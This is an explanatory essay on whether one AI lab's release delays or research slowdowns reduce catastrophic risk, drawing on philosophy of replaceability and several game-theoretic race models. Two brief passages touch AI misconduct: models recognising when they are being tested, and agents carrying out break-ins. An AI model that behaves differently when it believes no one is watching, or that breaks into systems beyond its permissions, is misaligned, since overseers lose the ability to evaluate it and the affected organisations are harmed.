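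None of the figures measures attacks prevented, so nobody can say how much protection the nine weeks provided. Still, Mozilla's repairs are evidence that a short wait can help when defenders have the model. Firefox would have gained nothing if Anthropic had kept Mythos secret and given no one access for those nine weeks.

### How much safety work fits into a few weeks

AI has made some safety work much faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) in under three weeks. Computers can run such searches in parallel, but repairs depend more on people, who have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Anthropic now calls verification, disclosure and patching the bottleneck, though partners have also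 begun to use Mythos to write patches.

A few more weeks would make a large difference to outside testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. A team with four days would have 25 if the lab waited three more weeks. But many testers share a single connection with a usage cap. If they reach the cap every morning, extra days are of limited use, and the lab can lift the cap without delaying the release.

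Other problems with testing would outlast a short wait. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave when they are not. Harder tests can also be expensive to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious unpublished flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Its chief executive said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

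The value of a delay depends on when testing happens as well as how long it lasts. A later version of Mythos did markedly better in AISI's tests than an earlier one, so testing an early version can understate the capabilities of the model the lab finally releases. A release delay gives testers time with the finished model. Some evaluators would prefer to start during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before it is finished. A lab could test during training to protect its own systems, then again before public release.

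Finding out whether a model raises the risk of biological weapons takes far longer than a few weeks. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A lab that waited for a clear answer would fall behind by at least a model generation. Anthropic has instead added safeguards as a precaution. A few weeks may be enough to install a safeguard that already exists.

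The time needed to build a new safeguard is less clear. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced. It released Fable 5 a week later. Either the safeguards were closer to finished than Anthropic had implied, or it accepted weaker ones than it had described. In April it had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so at least some of the work had probably been under way for two months.

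A company acting alone cannot achieve some kinds of protection, however long it waits. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have studied the reasoning behind the argument that delay is futile for decades, mostly in connection with weapons. Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. People now call this the replaceability argument. Glover found it disturbing because it seems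 to excuse almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer. But he also thought it was hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions mainly by their consequences.

Glover rejected the common reply, "What if everyone reasoned this way?" The scientist is proposing that people take jobs developing weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise do so, and if everyone followed that rule, the result would be the same as before. Ignoring what others will do can lead to terrible conclusions. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and be destroyed. A lab that waits only because it would be better if all labs waited is open to the same objection.

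Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working slowly on purpose would mean years of deception, which might spread to the rest of his life. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer might still do more good by accepting, but he added that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI lab is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist.

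The comparison between the job and a model release fails because releasing a model doesn't keep a rival out. A scientist who takes the only job excludes the other candidate, but when both labs release models, the public ends up with both. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* draws this distinction for the arms trade, separating substitutive harms, where one seller's weapons merely replace another's, from additive ones. An extra seller may, for example, push down prices and let a violent regime buy more. Similarly, a second unprotected model could make misuse cheaper or help with a request that the first one refuses. The exposure formula leaves out any harm a second supplier adds, so it may understate what a lab achieves by staying out.

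Christensen also distinguishes what a seller knew from what turned out to be true. A seller might have evidence that a sale will do harm nobody else would have done, and it might later emerge that other suppliers were ready to sell the same weapons. The sale then made no difference, but the seller still had strong reasons not to make it. Labs are often in this position because they hide their unreleased models from one another. A lab that releases an unprotected model because it guesses a rival is about to do the same is gambling with other people's safety, even if the guess proves right.

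In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures the difference a person makes by comparing their results with what their replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. He uses this reasoning to defend some morally controversial but well-paid careers for people who give much of their pay to good causes. To apply the method, a lab must estimate how much later the dangerous capability would arrive, and how much better protected it would be, if the lab waited. The difference may be close to zero, but the lab can't conclude that just from the fact that someone else will build the capability.

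The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also relied on replaceability and later gave it less weight. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* points out that some people do work nobody else would have done, such as a journalist who covers neglected social issues. Glasswing may be a similar case, because another lab would have built a model as capable as Mythos before long but might not have let defenders use it first.

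Another argument for delay does not depend on consequences. Glover called it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. On this view, a lab should refuse to release a dangerous model even if the public will have an equivalent one the next day. Glover admired people who live by the principle but did not think it made their choices right, since others may suffer so that they can avoid taking part in a wrong. Someone who shares his view should not support a delay that protects nobody, even if it makes the lab's staff feel better.

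Glover's remaining objection to the scientist concerns what he called spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. Each person who abandons a currency, for instance, makes the next more likely to follow. Similarly, he wrote, acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He acknowledged that one person usually contributes very little to a spiral. Voters, for example, would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to notice whether a party had won 8,341,692 votes or 8,341,691. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and the others would certainly notice if one of them held back.

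## What one lab's restraint achieves when rivals respond

Rivals that notice a lab holding back may slow down too, carry on as before, or hurry to take its place. The arguments that a delay has no downside and that it is futile both ignore these responses. Several researchers have modeled how labs set their pace when each takes account of the others. In the most detailed model, a lab that almost stops its research, acting alone, achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that would result if every lab did the same.

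### Close races and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

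A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

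*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

so the leader chooses exactly that much safety, or full safety if Δ / *e* is above 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. As the teams draw level, the leader's safety falls to zero.

Knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if both know everything. By this reasoning, public rankings that show labs are evenly matched could make them less careful.

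These results assume that every team is willing to cut safety to win. Suppose instead that the leader, 0.1 ahead with *e* = 1, commits to full safety whatever happens. The second team can then win with a safety level just below 0.9, so it chooses that level. The chance of disaster falls from 90% to about 10%, although the leader loses the race. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their payoffs. The commitment works only with two contenders, because a third team level with the second would push the second's safety back towards zero.

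### A race with shared danger

In that model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nothing dangerous happens before the finish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time, computing power and the danger that every lab creates. Three labs start with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research, and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab takes 18 months and uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. Each lab chooses the share for capability research and keeps it constant, while safety stays at 5%.

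Danger comes both from operating a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger in all later models. A lab that goes slower therefore has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra knowledge is much larger than the danger from the extra months. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

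A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is none, every lab receives a value *B*, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth Π. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of the prize. For lab *n*, which finishes in month *T*ₙ, that chance is

*p*ₙ = e^(−κ*T*ₙ) / [e^(−κ*T*₁) + e^(−κ*T*₂) + e^(−κ*T*₃)]

The number κ sets how much a head start matters. At zero, every lab has an equal chance of the prize regardless of when it finishes, and at very high values the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, so a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other has a 55% chance of the prize instead of a third.

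### The hurdle for one more month

Hazard accumulates over time. If the total is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Let *V* be the amount *H* would fall if every lab delayed one more month. Whether a lab accepts the extra month on its own depends on how much of *V* it counts as a benefit and what it gives up by waiting.

With *N* labs, each lab's research causes 1/*N* of the hazard, so a month of delay by one lab alone saves *V*/*N*. But that lab waits a month longer for its payoff, which it discounts at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month, and becomes less likely to win the prize. When three labs are level, arriving a month late lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B* in the main scenario, so the lab loses 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of its expected payoff of 2*B*.

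Together the two losses come to 2.75%. The lab accepts the month only if its third of the saving is at least that large, which means *V* must be at least 8.3% (a fall of 0.083 in total hazard). For any number of labs the condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all arrive together and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The calculation also includes the whole hazard, so the condition becomes *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25%. The threshold for a lab acting alone is 33 times as high. A one-month delay that lowered total hazard by 1% would therefore be well worth taking for the three labs together, but none of them would take it alone.

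Most of the difference comes from the prize. Without it, the hurdle for a single lab would be 0.75%, and the labs would cut research to 0.33% of their computing power. The number of close competitors also matters. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0%, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6% and each lab puts in 95% of its computing power, the model's maximum. The race between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 was closer to the two-lab case, until Google caught up in the autumn.

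### When one lab slows down

Gan then makes one lab hold back and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every lab held back as much | Share of the possible reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
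| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The last row shows the most extreme restraint, in which one lab nearly stops, slowing to the pace a common rule would set. Its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. That reduction is hard to call futile, but the chance of catastrophe is still above 50%.

Most of the improvement does not depend on the rivals' response. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, because the lab that held back had been causing a third of the hazard. The rivals' slowdown accounts for about four points of the 18-point drop.

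This result depends on treating each lab as a separate source of danger. That is reasonable for faults in a lab's own system but much less so for misuse, where these figures overstate what one lab's restraint would achieve.

The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With the third lab nearly out of the race, each of them wins the prize about half the time instead of a third. An extra month's head start still helps, but it adds proportionally less to this larger payoff, and the hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%. But when three labs are almost level and one slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times *B*, so the others don't respond to a very small slowdown. By the same formula, if one lab drops out completely, the threshold falls to *B*.

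A lab that holds back this far finishes after 69 months, about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops to roughly 1%. Its expected payoff under Gan's formula falls by about a fifth, even though it is much more likely to survive to collect it. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. So the model supports the view that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, but contradicts the claim that a lone slowdown would do no good.

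Rivals may also respond to a lab's safety work. Suppose better methods make safety research 25% more productive at every lab. If the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development makes speed less risky, so the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. A lab that uses a delay to develop safety methods and then shares them should expect this speedup to cancel part of the benefit, about a quarter to a third in Gan's examples.

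If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them towards the dangerous stage together. Labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication is partial and late, and foreign rivals can read it too. It is still a reason to doubt that secrecy about capabilities always makes a race safer.

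### Arriving six weeks late

Few labs are considering a near-total stop. The prize formula can also show what a lab gives up by finishing six weeks, or 1.38 months, after two level rivals. With κ at 0.075, its weight in the formula falls from 1 to e^(−0.075 × 1.38), which is 0.90, and its chance of the prize is

0.90 / (0.90 + 1 + 1) = 31.1%

instead of 33.3%. If the contest is twice as decisive, the chance is 28.9%. So the lab loses between two and four and a half percentage points. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that would be $22 billion to $44 billion in expected value, which is a large sum but a small fraction of what the lab is competing for.

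A lab that pauses for six weeks will usually finish less than six weeks late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same model to study a single lab that stops capability research and then resumes it with its usual share of computing power. The lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months, so after six weeks it has about 17% more computing power. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the lab resumes research about 8% faster than it would have gone at the same level of capability without the pause.

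To find the new finishing date, add up the research capacity the lab has used. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so the total used by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. A pause of *d* months starting in month *z* skips some of this capacity, and the lab must make it up at the end, when each month of research achieves more. If the lab would have finished in month 18, it now finishes in month *T*, where

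2^(*T*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(*z*/12) × (2^(*d*/12) − 1)

| Pause | Start | Delay to the finish | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Month 0 | 15 days | 32.5% |
| 6 weeks | Month 15 | 36 days | 31.4% |
| 12 months | Month 0 | 5.2 months | 25.2% |

An early pause delays the finish least because it skips the months when the lab has the fewest chips. But the next model is late by the full length of the pause, so a rival may overtake the lab in the meantime. That matters if the lab needs this year's sales to pay for next year's research. The formula leaves out such problems because it assumes that the lab's computing power grows at the same rate whether or not it pauses, but investors might give less to a lab that has paused.

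Catching up after a pause also takes the lab through the later, more dangerous stages faster than it would have gone otherwise, and a pause that delays the finish by 15 days adds only 15 days in total for safety research. Gan assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If rapid progress is more dangerous in itself, catching up could cancel some of the pause's benefit or even make the pause harmful.

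The effect of a pause depends a good deal on how the lab uses it. In one of Gan's examples, a lab pauses for 12 months starting six weeks into the period and moves its research computing power to safety work. If that lab were the only source of danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 20%.

Combining the two papers gives an estimate of what this pause would do in a three-lab race if the rivals carried on at full speed. The total chance of catastrophe would be about 63%, and the lab would finish less than six months late with a 25% chance of the prize. If the lab instead nearly stopped for good, the total would fall to 61%, but its chance of the prize would be 1%. On these assumptions, a year's pause spent on safety achieves most of the risk reduction that one lab can achieve alone, while leaving it a much better chance of the prize. The estimate relies heavily on safety research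 being as productive as Gan assumes, which nobody has measured.

### How far to trust the figures

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's estimates. The same example supplies the judgement that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%, which determines how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan had no measurement of κ either, and chose the value that makes racing labs put exactly half their computing power into research. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from assuming that labs race at a particular speed and for particular reasons, and is not evidence that they do.

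Halving κ cuts the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it raises the share to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Anthropic's revenue did not follow first place on the capability index, which suggests that κ is low. But the prize in the model is leadership after AI surpasses human scientists, and today's sales may be a poor guide to that.

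The results also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, the hurdle for a lab acting alone falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. One lab that nearly stopped while its rivals carried on would lower it to between 18% and 19%, which is still around 30% of the possible reduction. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, labs would not choose the assumed 50% research share at any value of κ. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, so someone who shares the typical researcher's view cannot use these figures as they stand.

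The labs in the model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to what a rival does during it, for example by pausing for as long as the rival does. Strategies of that kind are the most likely to make restraint work. The labs also earn nothing from customers during the period.

The model covers the speed of research, not release dates. A release delay alone leaves the research share unchanged, so it brings none of the benefits described above. It could even increase the danger if the lab moved computing power from customers to research. In the extreme case, a lab that served no customers and put their share of computing power into research would finish in 14.6 months instead of 18.

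### Rushing a release, or waiting for someone else's

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release timing of two firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and release it in the second period if the test finds no fault. A firm with a safe system and the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe system causes an accident that costs the firm *L* and society at least as much. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm.

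The advantage of releasing first is that customers stay. If one firm releases early and the other releases in the second period, the first firm keeps a share *k* of the market, where *k* is more than half.

Suppose first that tests catch every fault, and that the expected cost of an accident from an early release exceeds the expected profit. The two firms would then earn most in total if both waited. Whether they wait depends on the gain from going first. If both periods count equally, that gain is (*k* − 1/2) multiplied by the chance that both systems are safe.

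If this gain exceeds the expected loss from releasing early, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the expected loss, both wait. Between those limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do. A firm that joins an early release risks only half as much as one that releases early alone, because the two firms split the market and therefore the loss.

The firms respond differently again if tests are imperfect and the two systems are likely to share the same faults. Each firm can then learn from its rival's release whether its own system is likely to be safe, so it may benefit from letting the rival release first. The examples below use the formulas of Choi and colleagues with *L* = 1.

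| Chance that a system is unsafe | Other conditions | Best response if the rival releases early | Best response if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Perfect tests, first firm keeps 70% of the market, risks partly shared | Release early | Release early |
| 55% | Same | Release early | Wait |
| 60% | Same | Wait | Wait |
| 55% | Tests catch 75% of faults, first firm keeps 55% of the market, risks identical | Wait | Release early |

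(The chances of a fault are high only because an accident costs the firm no more than one period's profit. If it cost nine times as much, releasing early would be a bad bet whenever the chance of a fault was above 10%.)

In the first case, a lab that waits has no effect on its rival's behaviour, which is what the argument that restraint is futile assumes. In the second case, one lab's restraint is enough to make both wait, provided the rival believes the lab will hold back. The bad outcome in this case is that both labs release early only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. In the last case, restraint backfires because the rival releases early precisely when it cannot learn from another lab's release.

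The size of the first-mover advantage can decide whether a rival waits or rushes. If the first firm in the 52% example kept 55% of the market instead of 70%, both firms would wait. This gives some unexpected support to the argument that a lab loses nothing by waiting, because if being first is worth little, the rival also has less reason to rush when a lab holds back. But if customers tend to stay with the first lab they choose, the lab loses more by waiting, and its delay is more likely to set off a rush.

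There are more than two real labs, and they don't know which row of the table describes their situation. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm, which is impossible if the system's weights are public. It covers accidents after release but leaves out dangers inside the lab.

### People playing at a race

All these models assume that labs calculate their best response, and none uses data on how people behave when they are ahead or behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another to develop a technology.

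In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

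A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even at the 90% maximum, restraint was easy to exploit. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. Being slightly ahead therefore mattered far more than in Gan's model, where a six-week difference changes a lab's chance of the prize by about two percentage points.

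Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither was confirmed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time from the second round on, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

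The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players copied each other. In the main analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis they had planned beforehand, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. If labs behave the same way, one lab's caution should make others somewhat more cautious, but these are correlations between successive moves and may have other causes.

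The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, by contrast, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. These results don't justify concluding that a lab that falls behind by waiting will later cut corners, or that a rival that pulls ahead will relax.

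The participants were also playing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A lab deciding whether to follow a rival's restraint has far more money at stake, and it could also suffer from a catastrophe that the rival causes.

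## When closely matched labs can hold back together

The players in that experiment could respond to each other's last move, but the labs in Gan's model could not. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since every lab would gain by speeding up again. Labs that watch each other may do better, because a lab has less to gain from speeding up if it knows its rival will then speed up too.

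Some executives say they would hold back on those terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### A race the firms can stop

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would hold back without any such agreement. In their game, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (top speed). Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety has reached. If the firms stop above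 that level, the danger remains until safety catches up, because the dangerous capability already exists.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns a profit at each moment of

e^(α*A* − β*B*)

A firm's profit rises with its own progress at the rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally. They discount future profits at the rate *r*.

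Only the more capable firm's level matters for the danger. A firm that is level or behind cannot make anyone safer by slowing down while its rival races. The game therefore builds in the main premise of the argument that waiting is futile, whereas in Gan's model each lab is a separate source of danger. Even so, the two firms can sometimes restrain each other if both follow this pacing strategy:

- A firm that is behind races until it is level.
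- A firm that is ahead may stop and wait for safety or its rival to catch up. It does this at once, after racing a little further, or never, depending on which pays best.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance together at speed *g*. If they are already above it, they pause together until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile. In that case both race.

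The lagging firm races because, if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait at all.

### When pacing pays

Suppose *r* is 0.10, α − β is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5. The hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. These rates are per period, and a period can be any length. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 per period.

If they pace, their profits grow at half of 0.05 and there is no danger, so each firm's expected profits are worth

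1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / 0.075 = 13.3

If both race, profits grow at the full 0.05, but the hazard reduces the value of later profits just as discounting does:

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 2% per period and 11.1 at 4%. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 2.5%, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β). At any constant hazard, firms that race forever will eventually meet disaster. They still prefer racing at 2%, because faster growth in the meantime is worth more to them than the distant profits they will probably lose. They count only their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, a smaller hazard would make them pace.

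This comparison is between joint payoffs. It shows which of two paths the firms would choose if they had to move together. For pacing to last, neither firm must gain by breaking away, which means that

value of racing ahead until the rival responds ≤ value of pacing

If the rival immediately notices that a firm has stopped holding back and starts racing too, the firm never gets ahead. It gets only what it would get if both raced, so it would cheat only if it preferred racing together to holding back together. If the rival takes time to notice, the firm gains a lead, which makes holding back together harder to sustain.

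The rival's threat to respond is also credible only if responding is in its own interest. Racing against a firm that always races is worthwhile, even for a firm with a lead to protect, if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.05, this limit is 5%.

| Hazard per period | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing |
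| 4% | 13.3 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 13.3 | 9.1 | Pacing |

At 6%, a firm with even a small lead would rather wait at the threshold for a while than always race, even if its rival never slows. Pacing is then a stable strategy, and always racing no longer is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing could reach a moratorium out of self-interest.

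The hazard can also grow as capability moves further above safety. Fudenberg and Koh then replace λ with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value, and the two limits do not change.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile falls from 2.5% to 1%. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research led labs to race faster. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms that pace advance at the same rate as safety, so better safety research lets them grow faster without any danger.

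Pacing also has to start early enough. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause for up to 3.2 periods to let safety catch up if the hazard is 4%, and for up to 5.7 periods if it is 6%. If safety is further behind than that, they race instead, because they don't think the eventual safety is worth losing growth during a long pause while their existing models remain dangerous.

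### Slowing down first

At a 4% hazard, both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows down must let its rival catch up before it can find out whether the rival will hold back.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and one period of full-speed work ahead. If it slows to half speed, the rival needs two periods to catch up. Slowing is worth 12.7 times the leader's starting profit if the rival then holds back too, and 10.9 times if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race as well. Never slowing is worth 11.1 times. The leader therefore risks 0.2 times its starting profit to gain 1.6 times, and should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 11% likely to hold back.

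| Leader's advantage, in periods of full-speed work | Chance of the rival holding back that makes slowing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 6 | Slowing does not pay even if the rival is certain to hold back |

A lab with a narrow lead loses little by holding back, and it soon learns whether its rivals will do the same. A lab far ahead would have to lose most of its lead before finding out. It also has less to fear from retaliation, because a rival far behind is already racing and can't speed up in response. On this reasoning, labs weeks apart are much better placed to try mutual restraint than labs a year apart.

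The loss from trying is also small with numbers other than mine. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with quite different rates, a lab with a slight lead loses about 1.5% if it slows down for a rival that never stops.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far we have assumed that each firm can always see its rival's capability. Real labs mostly see what others release, and they hold finished models for weeks or months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of *L* periods between developing a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it neither earns money nor causes danger. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen suggests that the other is pacing too. Otherwise, it races from then on.

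If one firm secretly races, it gains on its rival for *L* periods before the first evidence appears. By then it leads by (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival can never close the gap, because both now move at top speed. From then on, the cheating firm's profits are e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) times what they would have been in a level race. With a lag of three periods, that is 8% more if β is 0.05 and 25% more if β is 0.15.

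With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

1/*q* − e^(−*qL*) × (1/*q* − *R*), where *q* = *r* − α + *g*β + λ

and *R* is the value of joint racing. At a 4% hazard, with α at 0.10 and β at 0.05, cheating is worth 11.1 if the rival responds immediately. Its value rises with the lag towards 15.4, and passes the 13.3 that pacing is worth when the lag reaches 11.3 periods. If the lag is any longer, pacing breaks down.

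The longest lag at which pacing can hold depends heavily on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. In the right-hand column below, α rises to 0.20 and β to 0.15. Joint progress is worth the same as before, but a firm that gets ahead takes more from its rival.

| Hazard per period | Longest lag, weaker rivalry (β = 0.05) | Longest lag, stronger rivalry (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 periods | 0.9 periods |
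| 4% | 11.3 periods | 2.7 periods |
| 6% | Any lag | 7.0 periods |

Pacing holds at 6% with the weaker rivalry, however long the lag, because racing past the threshold is then a bad idea even if the rival never responds. At 2%, pacing would fail even with no lag.

These results count against long release delays. A lab that holds its models back for an extra two months of testing could race unseen during that time, so its rival has less reason to keep pacing. A delay meant to make one model safer could therefore weaken restraint in developing the next. The lab can avoid this problem by letting outsiders see its progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to this, for instance by having evaluators such as METR work inside them. A lab could then delay a model's public release while still letting rivals know how capable it is.

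The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is hard to reconcile with the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July. Without that assumption, firms would probably gain somewhat less from cheating, since a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from the extra progress.

Firms that cooperate do not always choose safety, either. If a firm's own progress is profitable enough (α greater than *r* + λ, as it is throughout the right-hand column), Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, at least when they can see each other's progress. Regulators who let labs coordinate their speed would therefore need to check what the labs had agreed to.

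### Detecting a secret advance in time

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other side can carry it out before the cheat has won something lasting. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time there is. The paper is about two countries that pause AI development together, but the timing problem is the same for labs. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only if

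detection time + time needed to restart < time the follower needs to catch up

A pause that is due to end before the leader can respond also limits its exposure. The leader must then develop at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, or it will lose the lead later.

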